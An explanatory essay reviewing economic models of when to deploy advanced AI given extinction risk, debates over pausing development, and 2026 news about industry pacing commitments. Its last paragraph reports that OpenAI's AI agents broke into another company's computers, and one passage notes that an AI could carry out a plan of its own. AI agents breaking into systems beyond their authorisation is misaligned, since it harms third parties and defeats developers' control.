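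If each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, as described above, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never start under either assumption, because 10% growth divided by 2% risk is five, which is below six.

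In Jones's second model, people run the whole risk once, when they first use AI. He calculates the highest chance of extinction they should accept:

| Satisfaction from consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows about equally with each doubling | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Levels off | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
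| Levels off faster still | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If satisfaction levels off as people get richer, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk to their lives, whereas doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200 justifies a large one. The case for speed therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth, except where growth itself helps people live longer.

Jones also finds that caring more about future generations can make a gamble more attractive. If AI halves the death rate, this concern raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no better medicine, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. The higher limit seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because people in Jones's model must choose between using AI now and never using it. If they could wait until AI was safer,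 later generations would get the long lives with less danger. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't go any lower, and that his limits apply from then on.

Houlden's 2024 forum post on *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing to Jones's model, and after Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, some cases favoured a pause. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), humanity should wait to launch AGI until another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than that year's risk of extinction from other causes. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk from AI each year, and the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, humanity should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. Someone who cares only about their own survival, and has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, would launch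 at about 7.5%. Binder worries about this difference because selfish developers might use better safety techniques to launch sooner instead of making the launch safer.

### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive today, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. If developers successfully launch *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person, he expects medicine to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years. On these assumptions, launching now rather than never raises average life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

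Average life expectancy is a poor guide to such a gamble. By that measure, people should welcome a treatment that was certain to kill 97% of them, as long as the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Similarly, in Jones's model a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree.

Bostrom then lets people wait while AI becomes safer. If the starting risk is p and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best delay in years is

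(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and ln is the natural logarithm. A negative result means launching at once. With his death rates of 2.5% and 0.07%, the formula gives these delays:

| Starting risk | Risk shrinks by 2% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
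| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages at the top are the share of the remaining risk removed each year, so a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% is 18% a year later. Very slow progress mostly favours launching at once because waiting reduces the risk only a little, while very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

But the death rate of 2.5% is much too high for the near future. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left die at a rate of one in 40 every year. That would be over 200 million deaths a year, whereas his own daily figure implies 62 million. Most people are young and won't die for decades. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true answer is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will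 die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still much longer than 8 months.

Bostrom's more detailed models support a pause late in development. He expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a complete system to examine, and more slowly once they have fixed the easier problems. He therefore recommends reaching that stage quickly and then waiting, usually for months or a few years, before using the system widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would also test the system during the wait and launch earlier if it kept passing. No single launch date suits everybody, since an 80-year-old or someone in constant pain has more reason to hurry than a healthy 20-year-old.

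Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would quote it to argue for speed even though it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people's interests, but that those interests could be one part of a more plausible view.

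### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study serious harms short of human extinction, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. In their model, any industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster that does damage in every industry using it, and the damage is greater if the technology has become more capable. Some industries can't switch back to the old one.

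Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely. Suppose people initially see a 50% chance that a new technology will cause a disaster, and a technology that will cause one has a 10% chance of doing so each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come is about 26%, and after twenty years it is 11%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in industries where a disaster would do the least harm, then extend it to others, slowly at first and then faster. Firms adopt too early if left alone, because other people bear part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each industry could correct this. If those aren't practical, the government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low.

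In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. The technology becomes capable of more damage every year, and the loss from a short delay is small compared with a very rich future. Besiroglu's calculation suggests the opposite, because in a bigger boom more is lost with each year of delay. The results differ because he leaves out the risk of disaster, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good.

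They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however little they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the conclusion generally reverses if people learn by using AI, since wider use then reveals problems sooner. Either assumption could be right, depending on the harm. A school may not find out that chatbots weaken its pupils' writing until the pupils use them, but a laboratory can test whether a model helps people make pathogens before releasing it.

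Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy that takes account of both the cost of delay and the risks of haste. A regulator would first decide whether a system could go straight to the public or needed a limited trial, and would use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw it. They argue that a tax alone isn't enough, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't see what each one really expects.

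Acemoglu and Lensman's result favours controlling the use of a new technology, as does Lehr and Restrepo's recommendation to tax automation temporarily. None of this shows that developers should invent more slowly. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it.

### Whether a slower pace would make AI safer

All these calculations depend on how much a year of waiting improves safety. Erdil thinks it might barely improve it. He asked Patel to imagine that researchers had stopped building larger models in 2016 and tried to make AI safe with that year's computers. He thinks they would have made none of the discoveries that researchers find useful today, and he expects a pause now to leave researchers in the same position ten years later.

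The example shows that a pause can come too early. It doesn't show that a pause now would be useless, because researchers have far more capable models to study than they had in 2016. Erdil's reasoning also fits Bostrom's late pause quite well, because if safety researchers need advanced systems to study, they also need time to examine each one before developers build the next. A company that speeds up every stage of development shortens that time.

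Delay also has risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence could protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases. Delaying it therefore tends to lower the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined. A pause could also create a *hardware overhang*, in which chips keep improving while developers hold back, so that AI advances suddenly when they resume. Bostrom adds that a pause might push the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

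The answer also depends on how close superintelligence is. Zvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, accepts that automating ordinary work sooner could make sense if superintelligence is decades away, as Mechanize's founders believe. If superintelligence is near, he thinks the founders' work will both leave people less time to prepare and make a good outcome less likely.

A company might avoid this problem by automating particular jobs without making AI more capable in general. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Zvi quotes, welcomed Mechanize because he would rather see specialised AI than a general superintelligence. Richard Ngo replied that Mechanize was pitching one of the least specialised AI products he had heard of. Mechanize wants to train AI to finish long tasks, coordinate with others and recover from interruptions, and Ngo considers these skills the most direct route to superintelligence. His objection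 is persuasive because an AI would need much the same skills to manage a year-long construction project as to carry out a plan of its own.

### Whether anyone can steer the far future

Erdil also argues, in reply to people who put future generations first, that nobody can predict how today's choices will affect those generations. He thinks economic conditions shape a society's values much more than its ancestors' intentions do. Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without any British pressure, and he thinks slavery ended mostly because it became inefficient. Languages and religions, by contrast, depend more on historical accidents. Patel responded by pointing to factory farming, where economic incentives may have increased suffering.

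Erdil also distrusts detailed plans and would rather have good institutions that can adapt. Before the Second World War, the British government expected more casualties from bombing in the first three weeks than Britain suffered in the six years of the war. Besiroglu adds that AI will probably spread through many companies responding to the same economic forces, leaving any one laboratory with little lasting influence.

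This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can choose the values of people a thousand years from now, but a much weaker reason to ignore the risk of extinction. A developer can prevent extinction without knowing what later generations will want, and those generations can adapt to almost any other mistake. Erdil's preference for flexibility also favours some caution, since people can end an unnecessary delay but can't reverse a fatal launch.

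### Whether one company or country can change the date

Even if Mechanize has little influence over when full automation arrives, the comparison between lives saved and risk added stays the same. A company that speeds up full automation by a week provides about 1/52 of the benefit of speeding it up by a year, and only 1/52 as much added risk would cancel that benefit.

A country that slowed down alone might not change much. Erdil thinks explosive growth needs only one willing country, and that the United States could achieve it even if nobody else adopted AI. Besiroglu acknowledged that other countries might embargo such a country, and thought this could plausibly prevent the boom.

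Governments often refuse to slow down because a rival might get ahead. Erdil doubted that a one-year lead would be enough for a country to risk a war. He pointed out that even China's missiles in 1990 might have been good enough to deter an attack. If he is right, a short pause is less dangerous for national security than people often claim, although a rival's lead of several years could be more dangerous.

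Bostrom is least troubled by a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but it would be more likely to exempt the military or never lift the ban. An international ban would need inspectors, because otherwise the countries that cheated would continue while the others stopped. He suggests that the United States and China might instead suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the computers were idle.

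### The dispute over pace in 2026

Häggström had criticised both Bostrom and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for arguing for acceleration. In September 2026, however, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, and Musk agreed with Amodei. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also asked for a slower pace.

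Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump was firmer, promising never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He made the promise on 29 September, the day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. In early October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

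Companies can slow down without waiting for a government. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into another company's computers in July. If the pause delayed full automation by two weeks, it was worthwhile for people now alive as long as it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.03 percentage points. If a rival reaches full automation first anyway, the pause may not have caused any deaths through delay.
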